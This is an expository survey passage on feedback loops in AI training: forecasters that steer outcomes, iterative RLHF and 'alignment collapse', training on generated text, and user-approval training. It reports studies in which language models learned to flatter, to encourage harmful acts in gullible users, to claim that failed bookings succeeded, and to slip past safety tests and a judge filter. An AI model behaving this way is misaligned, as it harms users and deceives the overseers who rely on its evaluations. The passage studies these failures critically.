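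A model can come to exploit its influence on outcomes even if its training never computes how a forecast affects the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. The model may search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Population-based training or market competition may select for models that exploit their influence. A model trained on historical data may also generalize badly once it is in use and can affect what it predicts.

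Oesterheld and colleagues devised a scoring rule for yes-or-no events that guarantees the exaggeration stays small, but it makes the stakes very uneven. An error near a probability of two thirds might cost a human expert millions of dollars, while the same error near one half costs a few cents. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar flaw. A model trained on such a rule would probably forecast poorly wherever the stakes are low.

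They also suggest training the forecaster against outcomes it treats as fixed, as repeated retraining does. This removes its incentive to steer those outcomes, but as in the bank-run example, training may still settle on the worse of two honest forecasts, depending on where it starts.

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each action the client might take. The forecast can then affect the outcome only through the client's choice, though a single forecaster can still exploit this. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the client takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the client takes the second, whose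 outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast is never tested because the client doesn't take the first action.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the client towards a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither gains. If one forecaster tells the same lie while the other is honest, and the client goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, the client takes the first action. The liar then scores −0.92 and the honest forecaster scores −0.69. Hudson proves that with a rule of this kind, the client takes the best action in every equilibrium and both forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

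The evidence so far comes from a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the action the client chose and less accurate about the others, and the client's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and benefit kept rising. It also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. If one has no information and always predicts 50%, its score never varies, so the other has the same incentives as a single forecaster. Two copies of one language model would satisfy the assumption at first, but may stop doing so once each has its own memory.

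The proof also assumes that forecasters do nothing except forecast. Suppose a coding agent predicts that a project will be finished by Friday and is also writing the code. It can make its forecast come true by working faster or slower, without its competitor's knowledge. The gain no longer cancels out, and a long task gives the agent many more opportunities to make its forecast come true.

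## Language models retrained on feedback they helped to produce

Developers retrain language models on text that earlier versions wrote and on people's reactions to those versions' answers. They often use these reactions through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answer they prefer, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *iterative RLHF*, the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the current model's answers and retrains the reward model on them, so that it stays accurate as the language model's answers change.

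Performative prediction can describe both kinds of retraining.

| Part of the theory | Retraining on text | Iterative RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed parameters, θ | The language model's weights | The language model's weights |
| Distribution map, D(θ) | The mix of human and generated text available once θ is in use | The answers that θ produces, with people's comparisons of them |
| Loss | Error in predicting the next word | The reward model's error in predicting the comparisons |
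| One round of retraining | Fit the language model to the new text | Fit the reward model to the new comparisons, then train the language model against it |

Iterative RLHF does not exactly match the basic theory, in which the developer deploys the same model that they fit to the data. In iterative RLHF, the developer fits the reward model to the data but deploys the language model.

### Which premises hold

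The convergence theorem for repeated retraining applies only when the loss is strongly convex in the parameters and smooth in the data, and the deployed model has only a weak effect on the data.

Neural networks violate the first premise, that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has exactly one best setting of the parameters, but swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports that a small reward network's loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 points checked during training.

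Training only a small part of a network can restore the premise of strong convexity. If a developer freezes every layer of the reward model except the last, the usual loss for comparisons is convex in that layer's weights, and a penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex.

Smoothness is hard even to define for text because it requires a measure of distance between pieces of data. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes it by most measures, but can greatly change what a network computes from it.

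Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that the sensitivity, or strength of the feedback, is generally unknown in applications.

In iterative RLHF, a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the language model. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the language model for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty has weight w, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/w) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose retraining raises one answer's reward by 0.5 relative to another's. With w at 1, the odds between the two answers change by a factor of 1.65, but with w at 0.1, they change by a factor of nearly 150, and the language model then produces very different data for the next round.

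### A router that meets the premises

Gao and colleagues studied a system simple enough to meet the theorem's conditions. A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers maths and common-sense questions in either a fast or a slow mode, and a small *router* chooses the mode. The router, the only part that learns, is a logistic regression on five features of the question, with a penalty that makes its loss strongly convex.

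For each question, the current router samples a mode five times, and the model answers in each sampled mode. A fixed formula scores each answer by its correctness, minus a small penalty for length. The developer then retrains the router, using the mode that produced the highest-scoring answer as the label. The router influences its own labels because a mode it rarely picks will rarely become the label.

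Near the stable point, a change in the deployed router moved the next router by at most about 0.066 times as much. This is a local version of the theorem's contraction factor, so each round shrinks the distance to the stable router about fifteenfold. The researchers could calculate this factor because they knew the router's probabilities and had a stored bank of answers. No users took part, so it doesn't measure how strongly people react to a chatbot.

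The purpose of the study was to put confidence regions around the stable router. With a finite sample, the developer fits a slightly wrong router, which then collects slightly different data. For a router with one parameter, the variance of the error follows

next variance = g² × current variance + σ²,

where g is the feedback strength and σ² is the new sampling error. It settles at σ²/(1 − g²). At g = 0.066 the inherited error adds only 0.4% to the variance. At g = 0.57, which Gao and colleagues produced in a simulated lending market, it adds about 48%.

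They repeated each experiment 10,000 times and counted how often a nominal 95% confidence region contained the stable model.

| Method | Router, g = 0.066 | Lending market, g = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| One fit, no retraining | 84.9% | 4.4% |
| Repeated retraining, ignoring inherited error | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Repeated retraining, including inherited error | 98.6% | 96.6% |

The regions after retraining allow for the remaining distance to the stable model, so some have coverage above 95%. This allowance is calculated from a worst-case contraction factor, which is much closer to one than the measured 0.066. The researchers therefore waited 55 rounds, although a few would probably have been enough.

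The stable router can be estimated precisely and still perform poorly. On the maths questions, answers in the slow mode scored 0.71 on average and answers in the fast mode 0.11. The stable router chose the slow mode for only 56% of these questions and scored 0.45, barely better than the 0.41 from choosing at random. Using the slow mode for 90% of the questions, the most the design allows, would have scored about 0.65. The penalty that makes the loss strongly convex is probably part of the reason, because it also pushes the router towards an even split between the modes.

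### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues examine what happens when the language model can exploit errors in its reward model. They treat iterative RLHF as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the language model, or policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model. After the policy produces answers, the developer fits the reward model's parameters, φ\*(θ), to people's judgments of those answers.

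Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average reward under a reward model φ, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A policy that anticipated the follower's response would maximize F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of F has two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ).

The first is the ordinary policy term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the *steering term*, which measures how a change in the policy's answers changes the next reward model, and how that changes the policy's reward. Standard training uses only the policy term.

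To see what this omission can do, suppose readers give one-page briefings a 3 and two-page briefings a 2, but a crude reward model scores each briefing as φ times its number of pages.

1. The assistant sends one-page briefings, and the developer fits φ = 3. The reward model is right about one page but predicts a 6 for two.
2. Training against this reward model switches the assistant to two pages. Readers give a 2, and the developer refits φ to 1.
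3. The reward model is now right about two pages and predicts a 1 for one page, so the assistant has no reason to switch back.

Retraining has led the assistant to send the long briefing, which is the worse one. If the assistant starts with one-page briefings and sends slightly more long ones, the policy term is +3 per unit of their share, because each long briefing adds three points of predicted reward. The steering term is −8, because the new ratings lower φ sharply. The total is −5, so a policy that followed the full gradient would keep sending one-page briefings.

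Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure *alignment collapse*. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers does not bring it back. They prove that, with a linear reward model in an idealized loop, training converges to a policy whose utility is below the maximum. In performative prediction terms, the loop reaches a stable point that is not optimal.

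They also simulated a policy that chooses a point in ten dimensions, with a small neural network as its reward model. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away from it. A larger network mostly prevented this drift, as did training the original network on all past data instead of a short recent window. Both results suggest trying a better reward model first.

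### The correction and its test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the steering term back, a method they call *foresighted policy optimization*. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large models. Their approximation considers only how training the reward model on an answer would change the score of that same answer. With squared error, the correction for an answer with predicted reward r and true utility U is

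−(r − U)g²,

where g is the length of the gradient of r with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer gets a deduction and an underrated one gets a bonus.

This version requires a known U. If the correction has weight k and c stands for kg², the corrected score is (1 − c)r + cU, a blend of the predicted reward and the true utility, which should help. The second version doesn't require U. It uses the change in the reward model's score for an answer between the model's last two updates. A falling score suggests that the earlier score was too high.

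The test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, the method picked one, and the researchers trained the model on it. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for human judges. Afterwards, a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers that the trained models gave on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

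| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without them, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| With true preferences, against without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The middle row matters most, because a real developer doesn't know the true preference for every candidate answer. That row's result is weak evidence, because the researchers trained each version with only one random seed and the p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

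The first row is also flawed because the frozen model's "utility" for an answer was based on the probability it assigned to the text, and the policy started as the same model. The correction may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Some of the corrected policy's successes may also reflect caution. For example, it declined to say what percentage of the brain people use, and the judge was instructed to penalize confident errors. None of the comparisons includes the model before training, so they don't show that ordinary training made it worse.

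### Foresight as a remedy and as a danger

In the theory of user tampering, the problem is foresight, which lets a system gain by changing its users. Gauthier and colleagues instead blame short-sighted training and recommend foresight. The two positions are compatible because, in Gauthier and colleagues' model, people's true utility stays fixed and only the reward model changes.

The simplest case makes this exact. Suppose the developer fits the reward model by squared error and the model can shift all its scores by a constant. The best fit then has an average error of zero on the policy's answers, since otherwise a shift would improve it. The average predicted reward after retraining therefore equals the average true utility, and apart from the penalty,

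F(θ) = the average of U over the answers that θ produces.

A policy with perfect foresight gains nothing from misleading the reward model in this case, because the next round of ratings will correct the reward model. The policy can score well after retraining only by giving answers that people value.

The guarantee is weaker for the pairwise comparisons that developers normally use. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so the average error need not be zero. A foresighted policy might therefore find answers that lead the reward model to overrate it. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overestimating them. Their approximation looks safer than the exact term because it always penalizes overrated answers.

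The argument fails if users' preferences can change. The subscribers in the first section can acquire a taste for alarm, so an accurate reward model would eventually give 4 to an assistant that stays calm and 5 to one that becomes alarming. Training that accounts for how the reward model will be retrained therefore produces an alarming assistant, while short-sighted training keeps an initially calm assistant calm.

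The version of the correction that doesn't use true preferences could even speed up such a change. Suppose that over a month the reward model's score for alarming briefings rises from 3.0 to 3.5 because subscribers are acquiring a taste for them, while the score for calm ones falls from 4.0 to 3.8. Without the correction, calm briefings still win. The correction adds each score's latest change, which gives 4.0 for alarming briefings and 3.6 for calm ones, so alarming briefings win. The method treats a rising score as a sign that the reward model had underrated an answer, and it cannot detect that the raters have changed.

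A developer could check for this by also collecting ratings from people who have not used the assistant. If these people keep scoring alarming briefings at 3 while subscribers' scores rise, the subscribers have probably changed. In principle, training could also count the policy's effect on the reward model but exclude its effect on the user state, as path-specific objectives do.

### Mixing real and generated text

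Language models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Hardt applies the stable-signal idea to this loop, with real text as the signal. Let P\* be the true probabilities of the next word in real text, P the current model's probabilities, and s the share of generated text in the next training set. If training fits the data perfectly, then

next P = (1 − s)P\* + sP.

Subtracting P\* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's error by s. Even with 90% generated text, 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth. With no real text, the model does not change.

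The error can also shrink to zero when the share of real text falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the second round uses one half real text, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the error after T rounds is 1/T of its initial size. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

Keeping all past data greatly slows the fall in error. If each round adds 10% real and 90% generated text to a growing pool, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so cutting it to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds. Keeping all past data did prevent collapse in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, but their old data contained correct judgments of old answers, which remain useful while people's preferences stay fixed. The generated text in this pool instead contains the errors of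 the models that wrote it.

Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, but a finite sample can miss rare words. A word with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a sample of a thousand words 37% of the time. A model that fits such a sample exactly will never produce that word again unless it is later trained on real text that contains it. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained language models on their own output, using logical expressions so that they could check whether each output was correct. The outputs were correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it.

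### When users select the text and change with it

In Hardt's recursion, generated text enters the next training set unfiltered. In practice, people choose which outputs to keep, repost or rate highly, and their choices may depend on what they have already seen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models both effects.

Each item the model can produce has a list of features, and the user state u is a list of preferences over them. An item's score, between −1 and 1, measures how well its features match u. The user sees several outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^(τ × score). This is the choice rule that Carroll and colleagues assumed in their 2022 recommender study, with τ, the user's selectivity, in place of k. Each round then has two updates:

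next model = (1 − s) × reference data + s × the outputs users picked

next u = (1 − b)u + b × average features of the new model's outputs.

As before, s is the share of generated data. The reference data stay fixed, and b is the rate at which preferences drift towards the model's output.

Without reference data, the loop can end with the model producing only one item and users preferring that item. Wei and colleagues prove that any item with distinct features can become that single item if it starts with a large enough advantage.

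The style that comes to dominate need not be the one users preferred at first. Suppose a model writes briefings in two styles, alarming and calm, with unrelated features, and 90% of its briefings are alarming at the start. Subscribers initially score calm briefings 0.1 higher. Let τ be 1 and b be 0.1, and let users choose among very many outputs. After two rounds, their preference has reversed, and after ten, 99% of the model's briefings are alarming. If preferences had stayed fixed, the share of calm briefings would have grown every round until they made up nearly all the output.

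The researchers tested the loop with image generators and with GPT-2, an early language model. In the main test, simulated users started out preferring pictures of aeroplanes, and aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds of purely generated data. Users who started out preferring cats ended up with cats. These results mostly show the effect of selection, because preferences moved by only 1% of the gap each round and had little room to change, having started at an extreme that matched the category that came to dominate.

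When 90% of each training set consisted of real images, the output stayed close to an even mix whichever preference the users started with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data produces a single equilibrium, which the loop reaches from every starting point. Their proof uses two constants. One bounds how strongly a change in the model affects the users' selections, and the other bounds the effect of a change in preferences:

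L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_u = 2τe^(4τ).

The proof requires s(L_p + 2L_u) < 1, where s is the share of the data that is not reference data. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_u about 109, so L_p + 2L_u is about 357 and s must be below 0.28%. More than 99.7% of the data must therefore be reference data. If preferences were frozen, only L_p would matter, and the limit on s would be 0.72%.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. At τ = 0, users pick at random and the model follows Hardt's recursion, which converges for any s below one, but the proof covers s only up to one sixth. In the example with two styles, if the reference data are half calm and half alarming, an exact calculation shows that the loop has a single equilibrium whenever s is below 1/(1 + τ/2).

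| Selectivity, τ | Generated share the proof allows | Generated share the two-style example tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 67% |
| 5 | About one part in ten billion | 29% |

The image experiments used τ = 5 and 10% generated data, about a billion times more than the proof allows, and still stayed close to an even mix. But the loop does need some reference data. With τ = 1 and 90% generated data, the two-style example has two stable outcomes, one with 91% alarming briefings and one with 91% calm ones, and the starting point determines which one the loop reaches.

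When there is only one equilibrium, whoever chooses the reference data has a lot of power. At equilibrium, u equals the average features of the model's output, so the reference data help determine what users end up wanting. Wei and colleagues used this deliberately, looking for the cheapest mixture that would keep each of four rare image classes at 8% or more of the output.

| Reference data | Generated share | Cost | Smallest share of a protected class |
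|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mixture met the target at two thirds the cost of the even mix that also met it. Its share of generated data is far outside the range the proof covers, so only the experiment supports the result.

Reference data can stabilize the loop only if they stay independent of the model. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that using a language model to write changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. New human text may therefore already be influenced by the model. Text from before such models existed avoids this problem but becomes outdated.

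### Users who drop out of the data

The model also uses a single u for everyone, so it can't represent one group of users leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that serves one group badly. Members of that group send fewer requests, so the next training set contains less of their data.

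Wang and colleagues simulated such feedback on three tasks because they had no access to preference data from real products. They tested both full retraining and fine-tuning the latest model in small steps. The loop increased preference bias (roughly, a tendency to favour some things over others) and decreased disparate bias (roughly, a gap in how well the model serves different groups). That gap can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse answers, so the decrease is not necessarily an improvement.

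One proposed remedy is to generate candidate training examples and keep only those that pass a reward-based test. This can remove biased examples if the reward doesn't share the bias, but it can't replace the requests that people stopped sending.

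## Language models trained for user approval

A thumbs-up from a user costs a developer nothing, while comparisons by paid raters are expensive, so companies have good reason to train on users' ratings directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the first detailed test of what a language model learns from such ratings when some users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

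1. The current model talks to a fresh sample of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only separate good and bad examples, not two answers to the same prompt.

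This is a form of repeated retraining, but each round uses new simulated users, so none of them have been influenced by a model from an earlier round. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Opening situations | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted approval for it |
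| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking help | 12,800 | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out risks, so that more users tried smoking, gambling and the like |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medicine from work and replacing it after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory.

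### Harm aimed at a few users

In those runs, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings. Williams and colleagues then mixed two groups of users in the therapy setting. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for approving of bad habits, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to advise everyone else properly.

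The model learned to target gullible users even when their profiles did not describe them as gullible. In one version of the experiment, half the users were exploitable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue, and learned this faster than with explicit descriptions. When the opening gave no clue, the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. Paid raters are harder to target in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

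Two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were exploitable, training made no difference to the scores, presumably because general test questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

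Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's test scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

Filtering worked better, but unevenly. Before each round of training, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking fail. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

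### Exploiting users or changing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if it would have learned a different policy had its outputs not affected the user's later state. This definition gives different results across the four settings.

In the therapy talk and political questions tasks, the model gives one reply and receives one rating. The reply has no later user state to influence, so cutting the causal link between them would change nothing. The model exploits a wish for approval that the user already has. A reply could persuade someone before they rate it, but under the definition, this counts as part of the response to the present message.

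False confirmations in booking help are mostly exploitation too. A false confirmation changes the user's beliefs, which are part of the user state u, and this may affect the second rating. But the lie earns a better first rating than admitting failure, so a model trained without that link would probably lie as well. It is less clear whether talking a user out of a trip is exploitation, because it may work by changing what the user wants.

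Action advice comes closest to tampering. A user might be undecided about trying online bingo, for example, and the advice affects whether they try it. In the simulation, users who take the harmful action enjoy it and rate the next reply more highly. Suppose cautious advice gets ratings of 7 and then 7, while encouragement gets 6 and then 9 (these ratings are invented). Training on both ratings favours encouragement, which totals 15 against 14 for caution. If advice had no effect on the user's later state, encouragement would get only 6 and then 7, and the model would learn to advise caution.

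This case therefore meets the formal definition if the user's good mood after playing counts as part of u. Williams and colleagues did not train the comparison model, so this is an inference from how the setting works. They reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values, and call the behaviour in all four settings *feedback gaming*. That seems right as a description of the harm, since enjoying one game of bingo does not change a user's values.

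A remedy for tampering can be useless against exploitation. In the invented ratings for action advice, caution gets the higher first rating, so myopic training would solve the problem. It would not help in therapy talk, where training is already myopic. Scoring replies by the user's initial preferences would also fail there, because the user wanted approval from the start.

The remedy for exploitation is a better judgment of the reply. Someone who can see that the booking failed could rate the conversation, or the user could rate it a week later, when no ticket has arrived. But a later rating, like a long A/B test, can also reward a model for changing the user.

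The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of slow influence. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns.

### Simulated users and small models

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and harmful actions lead to better ratings later. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would, and that a few exploitable users are enough. This defends the therapy setting well, since some people do reward a chatbot for approving of their bad habits. The defence is weaker for the action-advice setting, because the researchers tested the case where only 2% of users are exploitable in the therapy setting alone.

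The original model was also small. Training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small by current standards too. A stronger model might be better at spotting exploitable users, or its safety training might hold up better. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions answers part of the objection about simulation, because the reactions came from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports tests of three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million prompts. The two versions trained for Love reactions received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the baseline. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

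The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which is far milder than anything in the simulations. Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety during training, which probably kept the model from changing more. However, Meta's average safety scores could miss harm aimed at a small group of users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each topic, the model wrote competing messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the winning message. In the version reported below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content.

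| Share of messages with | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

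Nine of the ten rates rose, but by at most about three percentage points. The figures in the abstract make the effect look larger and more consistent. El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but that figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's rate fell. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, although the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

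In 925 comparisons, real people favoured the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's 56.2% of the time. The gain in approval from simulated buyers therefore carried over to people, at least for sales. This is also exploitation, because the simulated audiences make one choice and do not change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update from the first section is the best-documented failure in a real product. According to OpenAI, users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update added a reward signal based on these ratings. Together with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

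OpenAI's automated tests before the update's release generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI still released it because trial users had liked it. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results are good.

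As in the simulations, users approved and the tests found nothing wrong. OpenAI's account does not compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The episode also fits exploitation better than tampering, since flattery pleases people immediately.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its full account, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help prevent exploitation, because people may tire of flattery or regret acting on it, but it carries the same risk as delayed ratings.

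### What users reward in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to adopt the model's value judgments or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

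The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some users reward harmful replies, although people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical users.

Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the model had written and regretting it. The method partly explains these low ratings, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. When users had adopted a false belief, they still gave above-average ratings. Delayed ratings may therefore help detect advice that people come to regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

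Training on these ratings would normally involve a reward model, whose scores may differ from the users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The selected replies were harmful about as often as replies picked without it, so using the model neither greatly worsened the problem nor corrected it.

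### Whether conversations change opinions

User tampering also requires that conversations change people and that the change affects later reward. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher. The higher ratings need not result from the changed opinions, since people may just enjoy agreement.

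Ordinary chatbots can have such effects without special instructions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to find the rule behind number sequences. An unmodified chatbot tended to give examples that fitted the participant's guess, and participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. In a group that received random examples of the true rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share in the chatbot group.

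In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

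The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and even a sycophantic chatbot can tell people something they had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, which agrees with the earlier study.

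Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Approval may therefore be highest at a moderate level of agreement, which would limit how far ratings from the average user push a model towards flattery. A model that can recognize individual users could still give more flattery to those who want it, as in the experiment where 2% of users were exploitable.

### Weeks with a companion

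The best evidence that use changes the user state comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make it friendlier or more distant, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the distant ones.

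Attachment didn't fall along with the ratings. The friendly versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and raised their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, friendliness had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. The month of friendly conversations did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

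Whether such a change increases the reward therefore depends on what the developer rewards. A developer who trains on ratings gains less from friendliness as the weeks pass, although friendlier models were still rated higher after twenty conversations. A developer who trains on return visits might gain more, if people act on their stated wish to return. Kirk and colleagues measured that intention but not later use.

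*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one did by theirs, and this difference grew during the trial. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so either the users had changed or they had learned to get better replies from it. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

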